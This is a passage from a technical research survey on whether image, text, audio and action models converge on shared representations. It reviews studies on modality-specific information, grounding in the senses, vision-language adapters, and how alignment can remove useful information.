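Huh and colleagues' hypothesis covers every modality, but most of the evidence about convergence comes from comparing photographs with captions. The impossibility argument applies whenever two situations are identical in one modality but differ in another. Such pairs are easy to find for sound, touch and action.

| Modality | What it carries | What a transcript or picture can miss |
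|---|---|---|
| Sound | Voice, timbre, timing | The transcript "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears |
| Touch | Texture, weight | A closed box looks the same in a photograph whether it is empty or full of sand |
| Action | Force, control, the effects of one's own movements | A hand on a jar lid looks the same whether it is resting or straining |

This limit is absolute for a given transcript or photograph. For example, no model can recover the speaker's tone from the words "I'm fine" alone. For language as a whole, the limit is mostly practical, because a writer can mention that the speaker's voice shook or that the box weighs ten kilograms, and text can reproduce the numbers in a sound file just as it can reproduce pixels. Weight is easier to state in words than to show in a picture. Timbre and texture are harder to describe. English has words like "hoarse"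 and "gritty", but few people could pick out a stranger's voice from a written description.

Acting can also reveal what causes what, whereas recordings do not always show more than what happens together. For example, someone watching a farmyard will notice that the cockerel crows before every sunrise, but if they keep it quiet, they will find that the sun rises anyway. More recordings of the same kind may never show whether the crowing causes the sunrise, so a model that learns only by watching can be unable, even in principle, to find out. Text often provides this causal information, because people write down what happened when they intervened.

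### Sound and video

Language models trained only on text contain some information about sounds. Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, trained a linear probe to match an audio model's vector for a sound, such as a bark, with a language model's vector for the object that makes it. When tested on objects left out of its training, the probe did better than chance for many combinations of models. But beating chance is a low standard, and the result held only for some objects.

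Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement with sound and video grows as language models improve. They used the audio encoder Dasheng and the video encoder VideoMAEv2, with about 1,000 captioned clips for each. Better language models were slightly more closely aligned with the video encoder, but not with the audio encoder. As with images, scores based on a small, fixed number of neighbours $k$ fell as the gallery grew, here to 100,000 clips, but held steady when $k$ was 1% of the gallery.

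The flat trend for audio is surprising, because a gallery of 1,000 clips tests only coarse agreement, and coarse agreement between text and images did grow with the language model's ability. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the audio captions may be too terse. If a caption is only "dog barking", a better language model can extract little more from it than a weaker one. This explanation is plausible, because Herbst and colleagues found a clearer trend for images on a collection with detailed captions. Repeating the audio comparison with detailed descriptions of the same clips would test it directly. Koepke and colleagues caution that they used fewer models and smaller galleries for sound and video than for images.

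A larger comparison of audio and text models suggests that the training objective affects how well they align. Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, compared 24 text models with 15 audio encoders on two collections of captioned sounds. They also used a language model to reword each caption in five ways, then measured how well each text model placed versions of the same caption close together and other captions further away.

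| Property of the text model | Rank correlation with audio alignment, Clotho | Rank correlation with audio alignment, AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Amount of training text | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Grouping rewordings together | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Sentence encoders, whose training rewards this kind of grouping, aligned better with audio than next-token models of similar size and often better than much larger ones.

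Mashiah and colleagues also prove a theorem that could explain the pattern. It converts each encoder's training loss into an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. For any two encoders, a version of CKA that emphasises near neighbours must be at least the cosine of the sum of their angles. Two encoders with angles of 20 degrees each must score at least 0.77, but at 45 degrees each the bound falls to zero and guarantees no similarity.

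The theorem assumes that the altered copies used in training share none of the original's modality-specific information. For speech, each copy would need to have the same words in an unrelated voice, but the usual alterations of a recording leave the speaker recognisable. An encoder trained on copies that fully met this condition would align well because it ignored the voice. The theorem therefore describes one way to reach agreement, by discarding information that only sound carries.

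The correlations should also be read with caution. The analysis of model size pools small sentence encoders with large next-token models, which could hide a rise in alignment with size within each group. The next-token models come from older families such as GPT-2, BLOOM and LLaMA. Caption noise, which Kutlu corrected for with images and video, could also explain why grouping rewordings matters so much. A text model that ignores wording will have more stable neighbours, whether or not it contains more information about sounds.

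Video adds motion and timing to what a single picture shows. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 121 vision and language models, using 1,024 clips of about ten seconds with ten human captions each. With one frame and one caption per clip, the best mutual nearest-neighbour score was about 0.21. Averaging an image model's vectors over eight frames raised it to 0.22, and VideoMAEv2 scored higher still. With more frames and captions, some scores came close to 0.4 without retraining.

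Zhu and colleagues conclude that much of the low alignment in earlier work came from giving the models too little data about each scene. Their conclusion is convincing, but it does not show that video and text models agree about motion. Averaging frames discards their order, and using ten captions also reduces caption noise and covers more objects. The models still did poorly on examples designed to be hard to tell apart.

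### What language models know about the senses

Koepke and colleagues, Mashiah and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues did not test touch, smell or bodily movement. Researchers can study these less directly by asking language models how people experience what words refer to. Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* and compared the models' answers with two large collections of human ratings.

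In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as emotional arousal, size and how easy they are to imagine. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including touch and the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions, but had to change "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because the models kept replying that they had no body.

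The models agreed with people most on the non-sensorimotor qualities, less on the senses and least on movement. In one analysis, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of qualities for which they found no evidence that it did.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
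|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern of decline differed between the two companies' models. The researchers also used RSA to compare how models and people arranged the words across all the qualities in a domain together. For OpenAI's two models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor qualities, but 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's two models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between them.

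Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements even though they could, or understanding movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also measure knowledge about experience rather than experience itself. For example, a model can correctly rate "rose" as something people smell without any information about what a rose smells like.

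Models trained on images improved most over the same company's text-only models on qualities that people associate with vision, including how easy a thing is to imagine and how much people experience it by touch. How strongly people associate a quality with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between qualities for GPT-4 and 26% for Gemini.

This fits the idea that images supply information that text lacks, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways that the companies had not disclosed. In a later result from the same paper, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain much of the gain that seemed to come from images.

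Newer models give better ratings, but do not use the knowledge behind them as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, taste and self-motion. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.87 based on how well people agree with one another. Larger models did better. In a closer analysis of two small Gemma 3 models, agreement with people on the sensory dimensions was still far below the human ceiling.

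The researchers also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories, such as sensory or social, and compared how often each category came up for each word in the models' and people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, when the ceiling was about 0.97, and larger models were no better. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating the words, but only 32% when listing what came to mind. Training on several modalities did not close the gap.

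Poor ratings may also understate what a model represents. Chlapanis and colleagues found individual features inside the Gemma models that correlated with human ratings, even for the senses that the models rated poorly. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from a model's answers alone that text lacks the information.

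### How much appearance text reveals

There is good evidence that text alone conveys a lot about appearance. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model LLaMA3-70B descriptions of things and had it work out the word for each. They used the model's internal vectors to predict how people rate things within a category, such as animals by size or speed. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, while agreement between two halves of the human raters was 0.95.

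The model did less well at predicting judgments that people made from photographs. People chose which of three objects was least like the others. The model's vectors predicted 52% of these choices. Guessing would get 33%, and differences between people limit any prediction to about 68%. The model did worst on choices where people relied mainly on colour or texture. When the researchers compared the model's vectors with a representation fitted to the human choices, the gaps were again largest for colour, followed by texture and shape.

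The weakness on colour is compatible with the 2024 study in which text models arranged 20 colour words much as people perceive the colours, because the two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. A model can represent orange as lying between red and yellow without knowing which colour a particular object usually has.

The same distinction may help explain why researchers describe the understanding of colour in people born blind so differently. Qihui Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. Ningyu Xu and colleagues cite work in which blind and sighted people differ markedly in their knowledge of colour. Both can be right, since someone may know how colours relate to one another and still be unsure what colour a particular animal is.

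In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults to order or sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour, even though colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed to rely more on inference from an animal's kind and habitat than on remembered descriptions.

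This suggests a practical limit on what people learn from language. It is easy to say that an elephant is grey, but people do not necessarily learn an animal's colour from such statements. Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models, because they can also learn about shape and texture by touch. Colour is the one feature in the study that only sight could reveal directly.

### Molyneux's question

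In 1688, the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch could, if he gained his sight, tell which was which without touching them. Both thought he could not. Touch and sight both carry information about shape, so the question is whether someone can connect the two representations without having experienced them together.

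In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Held and colleagues studied five young people in India who had undergone surgery for blindness present from birth. Within two days of surgery, the patients could match one seen object to another 92% of the time, but could match a felt object to a seen one only 58% of the time, close to the 50% they would get by guessing. The ability to match touch to sight then developed rapidly, in some cases within days.

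This study can support either side of the convergence debate. The initial failure suggests that touch and sight do not begin with a common representation, while the rapid learning suggests that the two are easy to connect. Newly sighted people might also have failed at first because they could not yet see solid shapes well enough to compare them with touch. They might have matched two seen objects by comparing simple outlines.

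Even if touch and sight had exactly the same similarity structure, the man in Molyneux's question could still fail to tell the cube from the sphere by sight. With just two objects, the only distance is the one between them, and it stays the same if he swaps them. Similarly, Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for their idealised encoders, the means and covariances of unpaired data cannot determine which rotation connects two modalities. If the vectors have $k$ dimensions, however, $k$ suitable pairs determine it. More detailed structure can sometimes replace the pairs, as in the blind matching by Schnaus and colleagues.

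Seeing and feeling a few of the same objects might therefore have been enough for the patients to connect two similar representations. This would explain why they failed at first and then learned quickly, although the mathematics does not show that people learn this way. Held and colleagues' first test is evidence against an automatic connection between sight and touch, but it does not settle whether the two senses share a geometry.

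### Action

There is less evidence about action, and the most direct comparison comes from a simple simulation. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained an agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid of coloured objects. The agent started with no knowledge of what the words meant and learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations. They then compared the agent's vectors for 108 instructions with those of language models and vision-language models.

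Alignment with LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and the vision-language model BLIP was 0.70 to 0.73 on a score based on the 15 closest of 108 instructions. Chance would be about 0.14 (15/108). These scores approached those between pairs of language models. Alignment with CLIP and the text model BERT was significantly weaker.

Milano and Nolfi interpret this as evidence that language, vision and action converge on partly shared structures of meaning. But they compared vectors for sentences, not for movements. All the models received the same instructions, which combine six verb phrases, six colours and three kinds of object. Any model that encodes the words will tend to place "pick up the blue key" near "pick up the blue ball". The result shows that a model trained to act can organise instructions much as a language model does, but it provides little evidence on whether force or control has a counterpart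 in language.

In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured what movements add to images, using 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm under human remote control, each with a written instruction. They trained classifiers to identify the instruction's verb, such as "push" or "fold", from the arm's movements, from images taken before and after, or from both. Movements added 0.059 bits of information about the verb to what the images provided, while images added 0.282 bits to what the movements provided.

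Movements alone provided 1.26 bits, and by these estimates at least 1.20 of those bits were also available from the images. The verbs "move" and "put" accounted for about two thirds of what movement added, because different movements can lead to similar final scenes. For "fold", movement added nothing measurable, since the fold is visible in the cloth afterwards.

These figures depend on what the researchers compared. A full video would also show the arm's path, so some of the 0.059 bits may be missing only from the two still images. The movement data was incomplete too, since it recorded the arm's motion and its gripper but not the force of contact. Verbs are also a small part of what a robot needs to know. For example, the same verb can describe turning a screw correctly and turning it in a way that strips the thread.

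Li and colleagues also found that the movement codes used by many robot models lose information about verbs. These codes compress a movement into a short series of tokens and are trained only to reconstruct the movement accurately. Greater compression generally left less information about the verb. The researchers then added a second training goal, making the instruction recoverable from the tokens by a vision-language model. The new codes kept more information about the verb, and success on simulated tasks rose from 43% to 72%.

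*RoboAlign* (2026) found that giving vision-language models extra training in reasoning about physical tasks often did not improve the robot models built on them, and sometimes made those robot models worse. The paper attributes this to a gap between language and low-level action. Rewarding the models' reasoning when it led to accurate actions improved performance, which fits this explanation. But task performance is only indirect evidence about convergence, because two models can represent an action similarly and still differ in how well they carry it out.

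Balestriero and LeCun state their first theorem for any modalities that observe one world, including action, but it applies only to encoders whose training compares two embeddings directly. A world model usually learns to predict the next embedding from the current one, often using the chosen action as well, and their analysis does not cover this kind of training.

Milano and Nolfi gave their agent the instructions during training, and Li and colleagues measured information about verbs rather than similarity structure. A more direct test would be to train an encoder only on movements and forces, without instructions, and compare its nearest neighbours with a language model's neighbours for descriptions of the same episodes. Varying the descriptions would show whether any disagreement came from details that people leave out, such as how hard to grip, or from the two models organising the same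 details differently.

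## What modality-specific information does to systems that combine modalities

Huh and colleagues left open whether the limit set by modality-specific information matters in practice. CLIP's success on visual tasks does not answer this question, because its image encoder keeps some details that captions omit. CLIP also misses details that matter. The MMVP benchmark consists of pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar but other image models represent as different.

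Vision-language models offer a better test because many of them join an image encoder to a language model that was trained separately. An adapter, a small network trained on images paired with text, turns the encoder's image vectors into vectors the language model can take as input. If the two models already had the same representation up to a rotation, the adapter would only need enough pairs to find that rotation, and it would then also work for objects that never appeared in the pairs.

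### Objects missing from the paired data

Gideoni and colleagues tested this by removing a few objects, such as zebras, from the paired data. The image encoder had already learned to classify photographs of these objects, and the language model could already answer questions about them. The researchers deleted every pair whose text named one of the objects, then used CLIP to find and delete other images that probably showed one. This removed at most 9% of the data.

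The researchers built the small systems by joining an image encoder to the language model GPT-2 and training only the connection between them. One system wrote captions, and the other chose the best text for an image from 1,000 options. The large system was LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model that normally uses CLIP's image encoder. Because CLIP learned from captions, the researchers replaced its encoder with one trained only on images. They tested each system on about 100 photographs of each object.

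| System | Detection with the objects left out of the pairs | Detection with the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a text (210M parameters) | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writing captions (210M parameters) | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" and one umbrella as a kite. Information about the stripes had evidently reached the language model, but the adapter had not connected it to the word "zebra". Even with more flexible adapters, the small captioning system still detected only about 2% of the missing objects.

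Some pairs showing the objects may have escaped the filter, so the large model's higher score may not mean that scale helps. An early version of the filter missed the spelling "tooth brush", and the 20 or so pairs it failed to remove made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved the large model's accuracy. The model still got 19.6% when it had to name only the main object, so guessing from context, such as mentioning a toothbrush in any bathroom, does not explain the score.

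These results count against the idea that separately trained models share enough structure for an adapter to extend to new objects automatically, but a suitable map could still exist. The small systems learned from COCO, which labels only 80 kinds of object, while the image vectors have 768 dimensions, so many linear maps could fit the training objects about equally well and still give different outputs for zebras. The word "zebra" never appeared in the captions either, so the adapter may have learned to steer the language model towards words that did.

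Huh and colleagues suggested that paired data might mainly help models learn faster. The toothbrush accident gives this some support, since about 20 pairs made a large difference. A few examples may be enough to connect two representations that are similar but not identical, which may also explain why newly sighted people learn to match touch to sight so quickly.

### Comparing 37 image encoders

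Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether better-aligned encoders lead to fewer mistakes. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in their image encoder. Eleven used standard encoders with the same architecture, and 26 used encoders trained further on a particular task, such as detecting watermarks or recognising facial emotions. The researchers measured each encoder's alignment with the language model using the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

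They then tested the 37 models on MMVP and three other benchmarks that have been difficult for vision-language models. Winoground requires matching images to captions with similar wording but different meanings. VLMBias includes questions about altered versions of familiar things, such as how many legs a three-legged chicken has. BlindTest includes questions about simple geometry, such as whether two circles overlap. Models with better-aligned encoders tended to do better on all four. But alignment was almost unrelated to performance on two tests of visual reasoning. Gideoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoders' general quality does not explain the pattern.

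That control would be weak if all 37 models did badly on the reasoning tests, because the tests would then be unlikely to reveal the benefit of a better encoder. Further training on a narrow task could also damage both an encoder's general vision and its alignment, producing a correlation without one causing the other. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether repairing the alignment removes the failures.

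### Current models on the same benchmarks

The BlindTest benchmark is now close to solved, although Gideoni and colleagues argue that such failures persist as models improve. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) found that four leading models averaged 58% on it, and the best scored 78%. Qwen reports scores of about 97% for three of its own Qwen3.5 models, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini.

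Progress on VLMBias is less clear. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (An Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but they averaged 17% accuracy when counting in altered versions, and 1% for birds with an extra leg. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings prompted the models to give the usual answer instead of counting.

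Batra (2025) reports in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* that this newer model correctly answered nine homemade questions, four of them in the style of VLMBias. Nine simple drawings are weak evidence of how the model would perform on the full benchmark, and the drawing of a six-legged cat included the words "Count carefully!".

Training on the right examples can reduce the problem. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two Qwen2.5-VL models initially scored 0% on the altered animals but were nearly perfect on the unbiased questions about animals. So they could count legs, but relied on what they had learned about animals when the picture contradicted it. After training on artificial pictures of animals with different numbers of legs, they scored between 22% and 35% on the altered animals, but improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects.

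Other tests also show rapid but uneven progress. Early in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did better than three-year-olds but worse than six-year-olds on a set of basic visual tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% on five other tasks, including counting, in Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026).

Developers can improve a combined system by training it on more paired data or by letting it crop and enlarge images. An Vo and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reached 90% on BlindTest with such tools. These improvements don't show that image models and text models have converged, because a combined system can overcome a failure even if separately trained models never come to share a representation.

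### Information that reaches a language model but goes unused

Sometimes a combined system receives a detail but does not use it in its answers. The speech model Ultravox, which feeds the output of an audio encoder to a language model, did this in an experiment with recordings of actors speaking in six emotional tones. A linear classifier could identify the emotion from the vectors in the language model's last layer 56% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. When asked to identify the emotion, Ultravox itself was right only 17.3% of the time and usually chose "neutral".

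Training the language model to answer this question raised its accuracy to 61.8%. The audio encoder and adapter stayed the same, so they must already have been passing on enough information about emotion. The classifier's accuracy rose much less, from 56% to 63%, so most of the language model's gain came from using information already present.

Information theorists call this problem mismatched decoding. A decoder is whatever turns a signal into an answer, and it is mismatched if its rule for interpreting signals suits a different source. Let $Z$ be the vector the decoder receives, $Y$ the correct answer, and $q(Y \mid Z)$ the probability it gives to that answer. A simple measure of the information it uses is

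$$I_q = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(Y \mid Z)}{\mathbb{E}_{Z'}\,q(Y \mid Z')}\right],$$

where $Z'$ is the vector of a randomly chosen input. Suppose half the clips are cheerful, half are tearful, and the vector always reveals which. A decoder that gives the right answer a probability of 1 uses $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. A decoder that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 uses $\log_2(0.5/0.5) = 0$ bits, even though the vector still contains the whole bit.

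A language model trained mostly on text can be mismatched in this way, because its training does little to teach it what differences in tone mean. It may even give less weight to spoken words than to written ones. In tests where a recording contradicted a written text, GPT-4o followed the text 23.2% of the time despite instructions to trust the recording. When a transcript replaced the recording, it did so 0.9% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 16.6% and 1.6%. Both are older models, but the results show that the form of the input can matter even when the words are the same.

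Mismatched decoding does not explain every loss. With the same actors, a classifier could identify the speaker from Ultravox's audio encoder 51% of the time, but only 20% of the time after the adapter and 14% at the last layer. Much of the information about the speaker had therefore become harder to recover before it reached the language model. Training on emotion did not restore it, since accuracy at the last layer was almost unchanged.

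The evidence for images is weaker. In three vision-language models, classifiers could identify objects about as well at the language model's last layer as right after the adapter. In one of these models, which used DINOv2 as its image encoder, removing the directions that did not correspond well to text reduced the language model's prediction error by 11%, so these directions, which held 71% of the variance, were evidently interfering with its predictions. But removing the text-like directions instead had almost no effect, so the experiment does not establish that the model relied on them.

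### How forcing alignment can remove useful information

One response to such problems is to train the encoders to agree more closely. This can make the shared information easier to use, but it can also push out information that only one modality carries. Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen prove a version of this in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*

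The theorem concerns linear encoders with a limited number of dimensions. Each modality has its own encoder and prediction task, and the second encoder is already optimal for its task. The first encoder must do well at its own task while also producing vectors that help predict the second encoder's vectors. According to the theorem, it cannot do both optimally if the second modality's data are good for the second task but poor for the first.

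Two features are enough to illustrate the conflict. Suppose an image shows an object's shape and colour, which are independent, and a text gives only its shape. The text encoder represents shape. The image encoder has to predict colour, but its vector has only one dimension. Let $\lambda$ be the weight that training gives to alignment, and measure each error as the share of variation that remains unexplained. Training then minimises

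$$\text{colour error} + \lambda \times \text{alignment error}.$$

| What the image vector contains | Colour error | Alignment error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| An equal mixture of colour and shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$ |
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The encoder does best by representing colour and ignoring alignment if $\lambda$ is below 1, and by discarding colour completely if $\lambda$ is above 1. Later parts of the system then can't recover the colour from the vector, even though the image still shows it.

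A second dimension would remove the conflict in this example by letting the encoder represent both features. This may be why Almudévar and colleagues found that contrastive encoders kept a lot of information that the other modality lacked. Alignment is most likely to destroy useful information when the representation has too little capacity or when training gives agreement too much weight.

Thoreau and colleagues used nonlinear encoders to test the idea on artificial images. Both modalities showed shape, but texture appeared in only one and colour only in the other. Predictions were worse when alignment was closer, although the difference was not significant when the weight on alignment was small.

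They found no such drop in performance when they used radar and optical satellite data to identify tree species. The optical data were much more informative, and the researchers suspect the radar added nothing useful. Both experiments measured performance only on the training data. The theorem also replaces the usual contrastive objective with a simpler one, in which one encoder's vectors have to predict the other's. It therefore shows that alignment can reduce performance, but not how often this happens in ordinary systems.

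### When alignment stops tracking performance

If alignment can remove useful information, a higher alignment score does not always mean a better model. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues examined this using their artificial data, in which they varied how much information the modalities shared. When the modalities shared all the task-relevant information, better-performing encoders were also better aligned. As more of that information became unique to one modality, the typical correlation between performance and alignment fell towards zero, and it was sometimes negative when more than three of the eight relevant features were unique.

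They also trained separate encoders of different depths on five real datasets. The table shows how the alignment between vision and audio encoders correlated with each encoder's performance.

| Task | Correlation with vision performance | Correlation with audio performance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising written and spoken digits | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Judging sentiment | −0.14 | 0.25 |
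| Recognising emotion | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Detecting humour | −0.38 | −0.37 |

Digits are the clearest case, because a picture of a seven and a recording of the word "seven" provide the same answer. In the other tasks, a face and a voice can each provide different information. The correlation is still positive for sarcasm, so unique information does not always reverse it.

This evidence concerns how well single-modality encoders perform, and the researchers did not test whether changing their alignment would improve a combined system. It is compatible with the comparison of 37 encoders. Matching a picture to a caption depends on information that both can convey, so an image encoder could help if it arranged images more like a language model arranges text. Changing a voice encoder in the same way might remove the part of the signal that is most useful for recognising emotion.

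### Carrying interpretability findings between modalities

Interpretability researchers try to determine what a network's internal vectors represent and how they affect its output. If all models shared one representation, a researcher who found the direction for a concept in a language model could rotate it into an image model and expect it to represent the same concept. This sometimes works for named objects. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, word vectors rotated from a text-only model into an image classifier changed the classifier's output in the expected way.

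The same step is risky for concepts that one modality conveys better than the other. A direction for sarcasm found in a text model might respond to exaggerated wording but miss a sincere-looking sentence spoken in a mocking voice. A linear map would still turn that direction into some direction in the audio model, even if that model had no matching concept.

The zebra experiment suggests one way to check a transfer. Researchers can leave a concept out when they fit the map, then test whether the transferred direction responds to that concept and not to similar ones. A direction for giraffes that also responds to zebras would fail. Researchers should also change the direction inside the second model and measure the effect on its answers, because Ultravox's last layer contained information about emotion that its answers did not reflect.

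## What a defensible claim of partial convergence would say

Almost no result could contradict the bare claim that image and text models partly converge, because any similarity score above chance and below 1 fits it. To be worth testing, the claim has to be specific enough that we know in advance which results would count against it.

### What a testable claim must specify

Researchers need to settle six things before they compute a score:

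1. Which modalities and data the claim covers. Encyclopedia captions describe their pictures, but much of the text on the web describes no scene at all, so a result for one may not hold for the other.
2. Which part of the representation should agree. Anyone who searches all the layers for the best match has to correct for the search.
3. How fine the agreement is. For neighbours, this means stating both $k$ and the size of the gallery.
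4. Which transformations the claim allows. Bosch and colleagues warn that a map with many free parameters can hide real differences between two systems.
5. Which baseline and ceiling apply. Shuffled pairs provide a baseline, but Gröger and colleagues note that ordinary shuffling assumes the items are interchangeable. If several captions belong to one photograph, the shuffle has to respect that grouping.
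6. What happens with more scale or different training. The formula that Balestriero and LeCun fitted shows how such a prediction can fail. It was accurate for runs of up to 133 million training samples. At 320 million, it predicted that an encoder trained only on good views would rank the right caption first for 45.5% of photographs, but the measured figure was 41.8%.

### The Indra hypothesis

Earlier sections introduced five candidates for a more precise claim. A sixth comes from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*. They propose that models converge on the relations between items, and name the idea after a Buddhist image of a net of jewels that all reflect one another. They represent each item by its relational profile, a list of its angular distances to every item in the collection:

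$$I(x_i) = [\,d(x_i,x_1), \dots, d(x_i,x_n)\,], \qquad d(x_i,x_j) = \arccos\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x_j)\|}.$$

In the example with five captioned photographs, the running dog's profile of ordinary distances is (4, 3, 0, 2, 9) in the image model and (1, 3, 0, 8, 10) in the text model. Profiles from two models always have the same length, even if the models have different numbers of neurons.

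Lu and colleagues use category theory to prove that each profile identifies its item uniquely and that the profiles together preserve all of a single model's distances. These theorems hold for almost any table of distances, including one from an untrained network, so they don't show that two models agree.

If two models' profiles matched exactly, the angles between one model's vectors would equal the corresponding angles in the other. The two sets of vectors, scaled to the same length, would then differ only by a rotation or reflection. The exact form of the hypothesis is therefore equivalent to full convergence. A partial form would have to state how closely the profiles should match.

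The experiments provide limited support. Lu and colleagues matched captions to COCO photographs and used CLIP to judge the matches. For one pair, the image model ViT and the text model RoBERTa, the score for the top five matches rose from 0.49 with the original vectors to 1.05 with profiles. CLIP's own encoders scored 1.42. The original vectors are a weak baseline because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates.

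The method also uses more pairing information than it seems to. Item $i$ is at distance zero from itself, so its profile has a zero in position $i$ in both modalities. Unless later processing removes these zeros, they reveal the right match. In the speech experiment, all six audio models scored 0.578 for their top five matches from sound to text, which suggests that the method returned much the same sentences whichever audio model it used. A fairer test would compute the profiles relative to one set of pairs and match a different set.

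### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Modalities and data | What agrees | Allowed transformation | Baseline or ceiling | Effect of scale or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues: information cap | Any | As much as the shared information allows | Not stated | A cap without a formula | Agreement rises to the cap |
| Gröger and colleagues: shared neighbourhoods | Any; tested on images, video and text | Which items are neighbours, tested with 10 of 1,024 | Any that preserves neighbours | Shuffled pairs | Agreement rises with capability |
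| Koepke and colleagues: coarse categories | Mainly images and text | Broad categories, but not fine order | Depends on the score | Chance and a same-modality ceiling | Agreement levels off |
| Bosch and colleagues: overlapping constraints | Any, including animals | Whatever the shared constraints favour | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on whether constraints become more alike |
| Balestriero and LeCun: the part the scene explains | Any with matching training pairs | The directions that encode the scene | One rotation | Unrelated encoders and a bound on the error | Depends mainly on the training pairs |
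| Lu and colleagues: relational profiles | Images, text and speech | Distances to all other items | Any that preserves angles | Original vectors and jointly trained models | Agreement rises with capability |

The claim that shared information caps convergence is hard to refute because no formula relates the amount of shared information to the maximum alignment score. In the example with cubes and spheres, CKA can be 0.97 even though touch conveys only one of the camera's three bits. With a formula, researchers could render scenes with a controlled amount of shared information and check whether the alignment between large models rises to the predicted maximum without exceeding it.

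Even without a formula, the cap and Balestriero and LeCun's account predict different results when two text encoders have the same size and training texts but different training pairs. If information and capacity set the limit, the two encoders should approach the same alignment with an image model as training continues. If the training pairs determine which directions an encoder learns, the difference in alignment should persist. Experiments with a fixed amount of training cannot fully tell these predictions apart, because one encoder may be learning more slowly.

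An experiment could refute the application of Balestriero and LeCun's theorems to real encoders, though not the theorems themselves. If a flexible map consistently did better than a rotation on new collections, the shared parts would differ by more than a rotation. In their captioning test, a two-layer neural network fitted to the same pairs did worse than the rotation, scoring 0.585 on COCO against the rotation's 0.802.

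The claim that models share neighbourhoods would be weakened if, after calibration, better models agreed no more closely than weaker ones. Gröger and colleagues found a rising trend for video, but only with the two larger video encoders. They suggest that the smaller encoders limited alignment. This is plausible, but the claim must then state how capable an encoder has to be. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on a weak encoder.

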